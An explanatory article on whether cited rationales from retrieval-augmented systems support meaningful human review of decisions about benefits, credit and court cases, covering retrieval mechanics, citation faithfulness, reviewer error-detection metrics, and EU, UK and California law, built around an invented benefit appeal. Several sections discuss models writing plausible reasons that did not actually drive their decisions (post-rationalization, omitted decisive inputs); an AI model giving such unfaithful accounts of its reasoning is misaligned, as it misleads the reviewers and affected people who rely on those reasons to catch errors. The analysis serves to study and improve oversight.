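# Retrieval-augmented rationales for automated decisions and whether they support meaningful human review

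## How a retrieval-augmented system produces a decision and its reasons

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model uses those passages to write its output. Benefit agencies, courts and lenders have built or tested such systems for decisions about individual people. These systems produce a decision or a recommended decision, along with a rationale, the written reasons the system attaches to that case. The rationale usually includes citations that link statements to retrieved passages. A human reviewer can accept, change or reject the decision before or after it takes effect.

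Reviewers rarely have time to redo the case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that research attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment in a debt case, and that the file averages 55 pages. Cited reasons are meant to let a reviewer catch most errors by checking a few sentences against a few passages. This assumes two separate things: that the reasons show what actually produced the decision, and that reviewers who read them catch more errors. Both bear on whether human review is meaningful, which requires a reviewer who has the information, competence, time and authority to change the decision and who actually considers it.

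### From rule book to draft decision

An invented appeal illustrates the steps. An agency stopped Ann Doyle's disability benefit after she missed a medical assessment on 3 March. She appeals, saying that she was in hospital from 2 to 10 March and called the agency on 20 March to explain. Under the agency's Rule 14(2), a hospital stay is a good reason for missing an assessment only if the claimant reports it within 14 days of discharge. Ms. Doyle called ten days after discharge, so she should win.

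Long before her appeal arrives, software cuts the agency's regulations, guidance and past decisions into passages called chunks. Designers choose the chunk size. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) used chunks of 100 tokens for a collection of Wikipedia pages, a token being a word or a piece of one. Worledge and colleagues kept each page of a court file whole, so that tables and headings stayed with the text around them. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vectors go into a searchable index.

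When the appeal comes in, the system forms a query from it, perhaps "missed assessment, hospital stay, good reason", and turns that into a vector too. In the standard scheme that Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, set out, the score of a passage *d* for a query *x* is the dot product of their two vectors:

$$\text{score}(x,d) = \phi_q(x)^{\top}\phi_d(d)$$

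Here φ_q and φ_d are the programs that encode queries and passages as lists of numbers. The system multiplies the query's list by each passage's list entry by entry, adds up the results, and keeps the *k* passages with the highest totals. Older keyword methods instead score passages by the words they share with the query, and many systems combine a quick search with a slower second ranking. Wallat and colleagues took the top 30 passages from a keyword search, re-ranked them with another model, and passed five of them on.

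Suppose the search for Ms. Doyle's appeal, which covers her own file as well as the rules, returns four passages: the record of the missed assessment, Rule 14(2), the log of her telephone call, and the hospital's discharge letter. The system joins them to the facts of the appeal and a set of instructions. This combined text is the prompt. The language model continues it one token at a time, each new token depending on all the text before it, and produces this draft:

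> The appeal is refused. Ms. Doyle missed her assessment on 3 March [1]. A hospital stay is good reason only if the claimant reports it within 14 days [2]. She reported it on 20 March, 17 days later [3].

The draft is wrong because it counts the 14 days from the missed assessment, when under the rule they run from discharge. The fourth passage, which gives the discharge date, was in the prompt but does not appear in the reasons.

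### Three ways of joining reasons to a decision

A single model wrote both the refusal and the reasons for it. With this design, the rationale can be a record of the decision because the passages were present when the model produced the outcome, but nothing guarantees that it is. Wallat and colleagues similarly say that citations a model writes along with its answer may or may not reflect what it used.

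A language model generates text from left to right, so if it writes "Appeal refused" before its reasons, those reasons cannot have influenced the decision. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, therefore have their mortgage system write its reasoning first, then an explanation, then the decision to approve or deny. They warn that a model which predicts first and explains afterwards can write fluent reasons that were never the basis of its prediction. Putting the reasons first allows them to influence the decision, though the model's internal computation may already make one outcome more likely before the first reason appears.

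The Los Angeles system goes further by checking the evidence before the model reaches a decision. One call to the model copies out the quotes and tables relevant to a legal requirement. Software then searches for each of them in the original file and discards any it cannot find. A later call receives the rest and writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" with a cited explanation. This limits the possible influences on the result to the verified quotes and tables, the instructions, anything carried over from earlier steps, and what the model learned in training, but it does not show which of these determined the result.

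Other systems produce the answer first and look for sources afterwards, which is usually called post-hoc citation. In Ms. Doyle's case, the model would write "refused, reported too late" from the facts of the appeal alone, and a later search would find Rule 14(2) as a passage that seems to fit. Such a citation cannot be a record of the decision, because the model did not have the passage when it wrote the answer. Wallat and colleagues describe citations from a separate later search as unfaithful "by design", even where the model saw other documents before answering. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found post-hoc citation in 18 percent of the approaches that draw on outside documents, against 58 percent that retrieve before writing. A model that has the passages in front of it can also write an answer it would have given anyway and then cite one of them, which Wallat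 and colleagues call post-rationalization.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared eight methods on four datasets and recommended adding citations after drafting for most high-stakes uses. Human annotators judged 78 percent of the answers cited this way fully backed by their sources, against 69 percent when the model cited as it wrote. The later citations also covered more of the sources that an ideal answer would name. Both results help someone who wants to look things up, but the comparison didn't test whether a source had influenced an answer. An agency that followed the recommendation could get better-supported statements but lose any chance that its citations record how the decision was made.

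In a third arrangement, a separate system makes the decision and the language model only explains it. Quirini, Guerra and Mariani describe this design in a conference paper, *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision-making processes*. A bank's scoring system estimates default risk, affordability and expected profit, applies fixed rules, and then approves the loan, rejects it or refers it to an analyst. After that, a RAG layer receives the outcome and the supporting figures, retrieves the relevant law and bank policy, and writes an explanation. In their example, repayments would take up 33 percent of the applicant's income, the loan has a projected value of minus €640 to the bank, and the explanation ties both figures to a section of the lending policy. The layer runs on ExperianGPT, which was developed by Experian, the employer of two of the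 three authors. The paper describes the architecture but reports no test of the explanations.

That explanation can be a record of the decision only by relaying what the scoring system reports. If the scoring system rejected the application because one fixed rule fired, and it passes on that rule's name, the language model can report the cause exactly. If the rejection came from several combined scores, the explanation is a selection from the figures supplied, and the language model has no access to how they were weighed beyond what the scoring system sends. Ms. Doyle's agency would face the same difficulty if a fraud score had stopped her payments and a RAG layer had then found Rule 14(2) to justify the decision.

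### Correct, faithful and plausible

Three words describe what can be good about a rationale, and Ms. Doyle's refusal shows how far they can come apart.

A citation is correct when its passage supports the statement, whether or not the model used that passage. The call log shows a call on 20 March, and Rule 14(2) contains a 14-day limit. A checker comparing the rule with the draft's third sentence would probably overlook the words "of discharge" and pass it. So a decision can be wrong even when every citation given for it passes a spot check.

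A rationale or citation is faithful when it reflects what actually influenced the decision. (Wallat and colleagues give a formal, causal definition for citations.) The same draft refusal could be produced in two ways. In the first, the miscounted deadline caused the refusal, and the model would grant the appeal if "14 days" in the prompt were changed to "30 days". In the second, the prompt also contained an old caseworker's note calling Ms. Doyle unreliable, and the note led the model to refuse. If the deadline were changed in this case, the model would still refuse but give some other reason. The rationale is faithful only in the first case, but the two drafts are word-for-word identical, so a reviewer can't tell from the page which case occurred.

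A rationale is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. The Doyle draft has dates, a rule and a correct subtraction, so it is plausible in both histories, at least to a reader who does not already know when the 14 days begin. Developers can increase plausibility alone. Cheng and colleagues train a separate component to make explanations for consumers more readable and polite while the decision rule stays fixed. The credit system's developers periodically adjust their model on past cases so that its text matches the bank's tone and format. These adjustments are not faults, but they do not make the reasons reflect the decision more accurately.

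### Where errors enter

Many errors besides the miscounted deadline could have produced the same refusal. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) sort 16 types of error by the stage that causes them, and note that early errors tend to cause later ones. For a reviewer, it is more useful to sort errors by what went wrong with the evidence.

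A document may be missing. If nobody scanned the hospital's letter, no search will find it, and the model may treat the lack of a record as evidence that nothing happened. When Leung and colleagues asked a system how much money a company had raised in December 2018, the passages did not cover the matter, and the system answered that the company had raised none. In Ms. Doyle's case, the equivalent sentence would be "there was no hospital stay", and nothing in the rationale would show that a document was missing.

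Even when the right document is in the collection, the search may return the wrong passage from it. Cutting text into chunks causes some of these failures. In another of Leung and colleagues' examples, the passage explaining why the Philippines has so many typhoons referred only to "the country", and the search missed it. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, traces further problems with legal texts to the way search by similarity works. An old version of Rule 14(2) with a seven-day limit would match the query as closely as the version in force, and a sub-clause separated from the clause that governs it can seem to state a rule that does not exist. De Martim argues that legal systems with retrieval now fail less by inventing citations than by citing real documents that are out of date or incomplete. The argument is theoretical and includes no count of such failures, but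 if it is right, confirming that a cited source exists has become a weak check.

A retrieved case can also match the topic of a question but involve people in different roles. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about a former partner who keeps entering the questioner's home. Two of its search systems returned a case about police entering a murder suspect's home.

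Even when the prompt contains the right passage, the model may misread it. Zhao and colleagues found answers that confused "shall not" with "may not" or credited a statement to the wrong document. They estimate that 8 to 29 percent of the claims in the generated answers were hallucinated, a wide range based on a close reading of two samples of 25 unsupported claims. Ms. Doyle's refusal contains an error of this kind because it omits the words "of discharge". A reviewer can find the error by reading the full sentence in the cited rule.

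Finally, the model may state the rule correctly but apply it wrongly to the facts, for instance by mistaking the date of the call for the date of discharge. *LEGO* (2026), a study of legal reasoning by language models, classified about 430 errors. In 15 of them (3.5 percent), the model had the right provision but matched the facts to the wrong parts of it, and in another 30 (7 percent) it bypassed an exception. These errors are a small share of the total, but they take a lot of work to check because the reviewer needs both the rule and the file.

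Checking can take longer than one might expect. The legal experts who worked with Zhao and colleagues took two to three hours to write answers to a batch of eight questions, but later spent more than an hour per question judging the documents that the search systems had retrieved. The researchers had expected the judging to go faster, though the comparison is rough because the experts were judging the output of several systems at once.

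### Scoring the review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes error detection as identifying inadequate system behaviour and deciding whether to override it. Four numbers measure how well a reviewer does this. The error detection rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the reviewer catches. Overreliance is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer accepts, so the two add up to 100 percent. The harmful override rate is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. Final accuracy is the share of all final decisions that are correct.

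In an invented example, the system decides 80 of 100 appeals correctly and 20 wrongly. Each appeal can only be granted or refused, so overriding a wrong decision corrects it. Three reviewers each handle all 100 cases, then rate the system and its reasons on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overridden (of 20) | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Right decisions overridden (of 80) | 0 | 10 | 4 |
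| Error detection rate | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Overreliance | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Harmful override rate | 0% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Agreement with the system | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Trust in the system | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Satisfaction with the reasons | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Reviewers B and C agree with the system equally often, but C catches 16 errors and B catches 10. The agreement rate misses this difference because it counts correct and incorrect overrides the same way. Final accuracy does not distinguish A from B. A approves every decision and B does a good deal of work, but both finish at 80 percent because B corrects ten errors and introduces ten others.

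If the system is right with probability *p*, and the reviewer has detection rate *d* and harmful override rate *h*, then final accuracy is *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*d*. This exceeds *p* only when *d*/*h* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), so a reviewer has to be more discriminating to improve on a more accurate system. At 80 percent accuracy, the detection rate must be more than 4 times the harmful override rate, and B is exactly at the break-even point. At 95 percent, it must be more than 19 times the harmful override rate.

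A detection rate alone would also flatter a reviewer who overturned every case and so caught every error. Signal detection theory, the statistics of telling signals from noise, deals with this by pairing the two rates. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA)$$

*H* is the detection rate, *FA* is the harmful override rate, and Φ⁻¹ is the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. *d*′ is about 1.15 for Reviewer B and 2.49 for Reviewer C. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious of all decisions raises both rates, but *d*′ may not change. If a new kind of rationale raises the detection rate, the harmful override rate shows whether reviewers have become better at telling good decisions from bad or only more suspicious.

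Published studies count overreliance in different ways. Worledge and colleagues counted only cases where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the answer right, which isolates the harm done by the advice and gives a lower figure. Many experiments ask for the reviewer's own decision before showing the system's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the two match, nobody can infer whether the reviewer relied on the system.

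All of these measures except agreement also require an answer key. For the Los Angeles files, three research assistants independently checked each case, at about 14 minutes apiece, and their majority view became the answer key. An agency that keeps only a log of overrides can compute agreement but none of the other measures in the upper part of the table.

Part of the appeal of trust and satisfaction ratings is that they can be collected without an answer key, but for the same reason they can't measure whether reviewers detect errors. Reviewers give these ratings without knowing which 20 decisions were wrong, so the most effective reviewer can also be the least satisfied, as in the table. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concludes that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people relied on a system when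 they should have. Evaluations of written reasons still rely on such ratings. Loan professionals scored the mortgage explanations of Cheng and colleagues for risk relevance, appropriateness and explainability, and consumers scored them for clarity, trustworthiness and satisfaction. Readers preferred the new explanations, but their ratings don't show whether a loan officer using them would catch more bad decisions.

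## What the law requires of explanations and of human review

Ms. Doyle has to learn enough about the refusal to contest it, and the official who reviews it has to do enough work for it to count as a person's decision. Data protection law in the EU and the UK treats these as separate questions, and a rationale that helps with one may not help with the other. How much the official does can also affect what explanation Ms. Doyle is owed, because the most specific rights to an explanation apply to decisions that no human has seriously considered.

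### What the affected person must be told

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

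The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22). A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too weak. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency objected that this would reveal trade secrets. In 2019 a federal court ruled against the agency. The agency had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, and the court found that she could not understand her score from this.

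When CK tried to enforce that ruling, the city of Vienna declined because, in its view, the agency had already said enough. She went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert. The expert thought the agency should disclose the data it had processed, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought that, to let CK check this information, the agency should supply a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK had good reason to want a check, because the score the agency had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

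The Vienna court therefore asked the CJEU whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can tell whether the decision "was actually based on the information provided". This is a question about faithfulness, although the judgment does not use the word. On 27 February 2025 the CJEU answered that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the decision used. An organisation cannot use the complexity of its process as a reason not to give one. If the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch between the two results, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain that as well.

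The CJEU also dealt with secrecy, which matters to any agency that buys its model from a supplier. An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret.

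### Whether an unfaithful rationale meets that demand

On its face, the phrase "actually applied" rules out a rationale that describes some other procedure. Suppose no official looked at Ms. Doyle's refusal, so the right applies, and the model refused her because of the old caseworker's note calling her unreliable. The rationale mentions a late telephone call and a deadline that made no difference, but omits the note, which is personal data the system used. Even if every citation in the rationale were correct, she would not know how the system reached its result.

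The main reply is that the CJEU did not require a record of the computation. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy Article 15, because neither is concise and intelligible. It relied on guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, under which an organisation should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. On this view, the agency must tell Ms. Doyle in ordinary words which rule it applied to which facts, but nobody has to show her what happened inside the model when it produced the word "refused".

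The reply is right about the level of detail, but it does not justify the rationale in this example. "You reported your hospital stay too late" is a fair simplification if the deadline determined the outcome, but it is false if the note did.

A version of the reply that is harder to answer depends on what counts as the procedure in a RAG system. The agency could truthfully tell Ms. Doyle that its software retrieved five passages, list them, including the caseworker's note, and explain that a language model wrote the decision from them. The list would show her which of her data went into the prompt, which is arguably what the ruling requires, but not which passage was decisive. The judgment does not settle whether such a list is enough, but it describes a right to an explanation of the result as well as of the mechanism, which suggests that it is not. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit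 assessment* (2025), also suggests this, since it adds that people must be able to understand how their data "have been used", though it does not bind the court.

The CJEU held that a national court could find an explanation sufficient if it tells the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A legal commentary from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, also considers this a good method. Ms. Doyle's agency could run her appeal again with earlier dates for the telephone call. If the miscounted deadline caused the refusal, the model would grant the appeal for any call up to 17 March, and the agency could tell her in writing that she would have won by calling by then. That explanation would expose the mistake, because Rule 14(2) gave her until 24 March. If the note caused the refusal, changing the date would make no difference, and the agency would discover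 that its written reasons were wrong.

This resembles the causal tests that researchers use for faithfulness, and it has similar limits. Changing one fact shows whether the result depends on that fact but does little to show whether it depends on the others. A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the agency would need to run it several times for each date.

Ms. Doyle would have trouble checking any of this herself. The Vienna court had proposed that information should count as meaningful only if the recipient can establish that it is accurate, but the CJEU did not include that condition in its answer or adopt the expert's list of comparison scores. The law therefore requires a faithful explanation, but the person who receives it must rely largely on an authority or a court to find out whether it is faithful. Dun & Bradstreet at least had a scoring formula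 to consult. An agency that uses a language model may not know what drove a particular refusal, and the ruling would not excuse it on that ground.

### When a decision counts as more than automated

The GDPR does not define "solely". Under the 2018 version of the same guidelines from the data protection authorities, human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The CJEU has also made it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. In *Case C-634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Ms. Doyle could argue by analogy that the draft refusal was the real decision if officials nearly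 always sign what the system writes. The analogy is uncertain because SCHUFA concerned a score passed from one company to another, not a draft within one agency.

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. For every significant decision that is solely automated and uses personal data, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human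 intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Whether those safeguards apply depends on what counts as "meaningful". The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions fall outside the rules on automated decisions if a person merely has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. Parliament evidently chose a stricter test for everyone else, under which such an opportunity is not enough.

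The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). The ICO's index page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), still showed the text as a draft in June, so the final version may differ in its details. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

The central chapter, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. A person should:

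- review the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- consider the relevant data and the factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement. In one ICO example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The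 ICO also gives an example where the involvement is not meaningful, in which a bank's system sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer objects.

The system at Ms. Doyle's agency probably makes its own decision, even though people wrote Rule 14(2), because the language model analyses a claimant's personal information when it reads her file and works out whether her conduct satisfied the rule. The ICO makes an exception only for systems that apply a simple rule set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop takes. A refusal of benefit is also plainly significant, and the ICO lists it as an example.

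The fifth criterion makes faithfulness relevant to the question about the reviewer. If the draft was based partly on the caseworker's note and the rationale omits it, an official who reads only the rationale cannot take the note into account. The official could avoid this problem by reading the whole file and deciding the appeal afresh, and the model's actual basis for the draft would then matter much less. An agency that gives its officials the full file and time to read it can therefore tolerate unfaithful rationales better than one that expects them to work from the draft. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

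Human review has a second legal function. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, distinguishes review that determines whether a decision is solely automated from review that an organisation carries out to comply with data protection law. The ICO uses the term "human intervention" for the safeguard that people can request after a solely automated decision. Another chapter of the draft, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), recommends giving the reviewer all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and requiring them to consider anything the claimant adds to support a challenge. Ms. Doyle could point out at this stage that the 14 days run from her discharge, and the letter giving that date would already be in the file. The agency would normally have a month to respond.

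Under the same chapter, if the refusal is solely automated, the agency must explain how and why it reached this decision about her, including which factors contributed. A general description of the system is not enough. The agency should also use a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) also warns against overly technical explanations. As in the CJEU's ruling, the explanation should accurately reflect the decision and be simple enough for a layperson to understand.

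These duties to explain do not apply if an official was meaningfully involved before the refusal went out, though other public-sector rules may still entitle her to reasons. An agency can therefore benefit from classifying a light review as meaningful.

### The EU AI Act and California

The EU's AI Act reduces that incentive by covering decisions in which a person took part. Article 86 applies where an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". High-risk systems include many used for access to essential services and in the administration of justice. If an official in an EU country had approved Ms. Doyle's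 refusal, she could still ask what part the system had played.

Article 14 of the Act covers the reviewer, but its duties fall mainly on developers. They must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

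Most of this does not yet apply. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, which include public benefits and credit. A system already in use by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

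The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful, because it covers only high-risk systems and the amendment postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that these were still under negotiation.

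California's privacy regulations, which cover businesses but not government agencies, also define human involvement. Their rules on automated technology apply when it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these rules. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A loan officer who read only the system's reasons would fail the second condition if the application file contained other important information.

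### What a reviewer needs and what a rationale can supply

None of these texts sets a minimum error detection rate. They describe the reviewer's position and conduct, so Reviewer A in the earlier example, who approved all 20 wrong decisions, could still satisfy them by considering each case properly. The ICO does advise organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions after a challenge, since frequent changes may point to a faulty system. Infrequent changes are harder to interpret, because they could result from either accurate decisions or inattentive reviewers.

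Taken together, the texts require or imply the following.

| What the reviewer needs | Where the requirement appears | Whether a rationale can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant evidence | EU guidelines, UK draft, California | Partly, by pointing to passages |
| The factors behind the system's decision | UK draft | Yes, if it is faithful |
| An understanding of the output and the system's limits | UK draft, AI Act, California | Partly, by setting out the output in words |
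| Competence and training | EU guidelines, UK draft, AI Act | No |
| Authority to change the decision | All of them | No |
| Review of each case before the decision takes effect | UK draft | No |
| Time to consider the case | Implied by the duty to consider the evidence | No, though it may reduce the time needed |

A rationale includes only the evidence that the system found and cited. The draft refusal did not cite Ms. Doyle's discharge letter, so an official would have had to open her file to see it. Officials also cannot rely on a rationale to reveal the system's limits, because a model that misinterprets a rule will usually present its misinterpretation as the rule. They have to learn about such errors from training or past cases.

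The texts are vaguest about how much time a review requires. None of them gives a number of minutes, although an official cannot weigh all the relevant data in a file without time to read it. The Los Angeles research attorneys spend about four minutes on each file, while the assistants who prepared the answer key spent about 14. Cited reasons would help make the review meaningful if they let an attorney do the assistants' work in four minutes, but not if they only make four minutes feel sufficient, because the attorney would still lack the time for a proper check.

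## Theory: when reasons could help a reviewer find errors

Reasons can help a reviewer catch errors only if they tend to look different when the decision is wrong and the reviewer can see the difference. A rationale that reads equally well whether the decision is right or wrong doesn't help, no matter how much time the reviewer has to read it.

### How much a check should change a reviewer's mind

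Before opening a case, a reviewer has some idea of how often the system errs. Anything the reviewer then notices, such as a citation that does not support its sentence, should change that estimate according to Bayes' rule:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the chance that the decision is wrong divided by the chance that it is right. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the reviewer would notice a given detail in a wrong decision than in a right one.

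Suppose a system gets 10 percent of its decisions wrong, so the prior odds of error are 1 to 9. A reviewer compares every citation with its passage, and the check fails for 60 percent of wrong decisions and 5 percent of right ones. (A right decision can fail the check because the model cited the paragraph next to the one it needed.) A failed check has a likelihood ratio of 60/5, or 12, which raises the odds to 12 to 9, a 57 percent chance of error. A passed check has a ratio of 40/95, or about 0.42, and lowers the chance of error to about 4.5 percent. In 1,000 cases, the check would fail for 60 wrong decisions and 45 right ones, and pass for 40 wrong decisions and 855 right ones.

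| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check fails | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Check passes | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| All cases | 100 | 900 | 10% |

If the rationales for wrong decisions are as convincing as those for correct ones, the ratio is 1 and the chance of error stays at 10 percent. Training a model to write more persuasively can move the ratio towards 1, because it makes the rationales for wrong decisions more convincing too.

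The ratio also depends on the reader. Ms. Doyle's draft refusal differs from a correct one because it leaves out the words "of discharge". An official who reads all of Rule 14(2) will notice the omission, but one who only confirms that the rule contains a 14-day limit will not.

Even with a ratio of 12, a failed check is a reason to open the file, not to reverse the decision automatically. An official who reversed every decision that failed would correct 60 errors and introduce 45, raising accuracy only from 90 to 91.5 percent. If the system were wrong in just 2 percent of cases, reversing every failed decision would correct 12 errors and introduce 49, lowering accuracy from 98 to about 94 percent.

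An official who had already read the file and understood it perfectly would gain nothing from the reasons. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove this for any explanation computed from the facts of the case and the system's prediction. Because such an explanation is derived from information this official already has, it can lose some of that information but cannot add to it. The proof does not cover an official who lacks something the system used, and who might learn of Rule 14(2) from the citation. If the official lacks nothing the system used, the reasons can help only by compensating for human limits, such as having four minutes to read 55 pages.

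In the same analysis, Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to calculate how much each of four kinds of explanation would convey on its own to an ideal decision-maker. Even the most informative kind conveyed much less than the records, which is a reason not to let the rationale replace the file.

### When an answer is easier to check than to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. Finding out whether there is any route through a large maze takes a long search, but if an AI system draws a route, a person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. The paper compares this with NP-complete problems, where a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a fast general way to find one. In contrast, a list of the factors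 behind a prediction that someone will reoffend describes how the system reached the prediction but doesn't let the reader check whether it is true.

Benefits decisions include both kinds. Whether Ms. Doyle called in time depends on one rule and two dates, so an official with the right passages could settle it quickly. If the agency had instead refused her because it did not find her account credible, citations could show what she had said and when, but the official would still have to judge whether to believe her.

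Fok and Weld also describe two ways reasons can mislead someone who does read them. A system may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, so nothing alerts the reader to the error. It may also give a bad reason for a right answer, so the reader may be tempted to reject the answer or have to solve the problem from scratch. In the example above, the first case is the 40 wrong decisions that pass the check, and the second is the 45 right ones that fail it.

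More controversially, they hold that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. If someone can verify the answer, it does not matter whether the explanation describes how the system found it. The version of Ms. Doyle's case with the hostile caseworker's note supports them. Even if the note caused the refusal, an official could read Rule 14(2), see that it does not support the stated reason, and correct the decision without learning about the note.

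That works because a rule and a few facts determine the outcome. If the question is whether to believe Ms. Doyle, the official has no independent way to verify the answer, and the reasons may be the only sign that something improper influenced it. If the rationale omits the note, the official doesn't learn what they need to know. Fok and Weld restrict their claim to isolated decisions and accept that people can learn from faithful explanations, over time, what a system is good at. An agency deciding thousands of appeals also has an interest in learning this about its system.

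As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. In all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. The other 24 showed either no such gain or a similar gain without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results were known, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgment.

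### Documents that the search missed

A citation check compares a statement with the passage cited for it, so it cannot reveal that a relevant passage is missing. If nobody had scanned Ms. Doyle's hospital letter, a refusal stating that nothing shows she was in hospital would pass the check as easily as a correct refusal of someone who had stayed at home. The likelihood ratio for this kind of error is therefore about 1.

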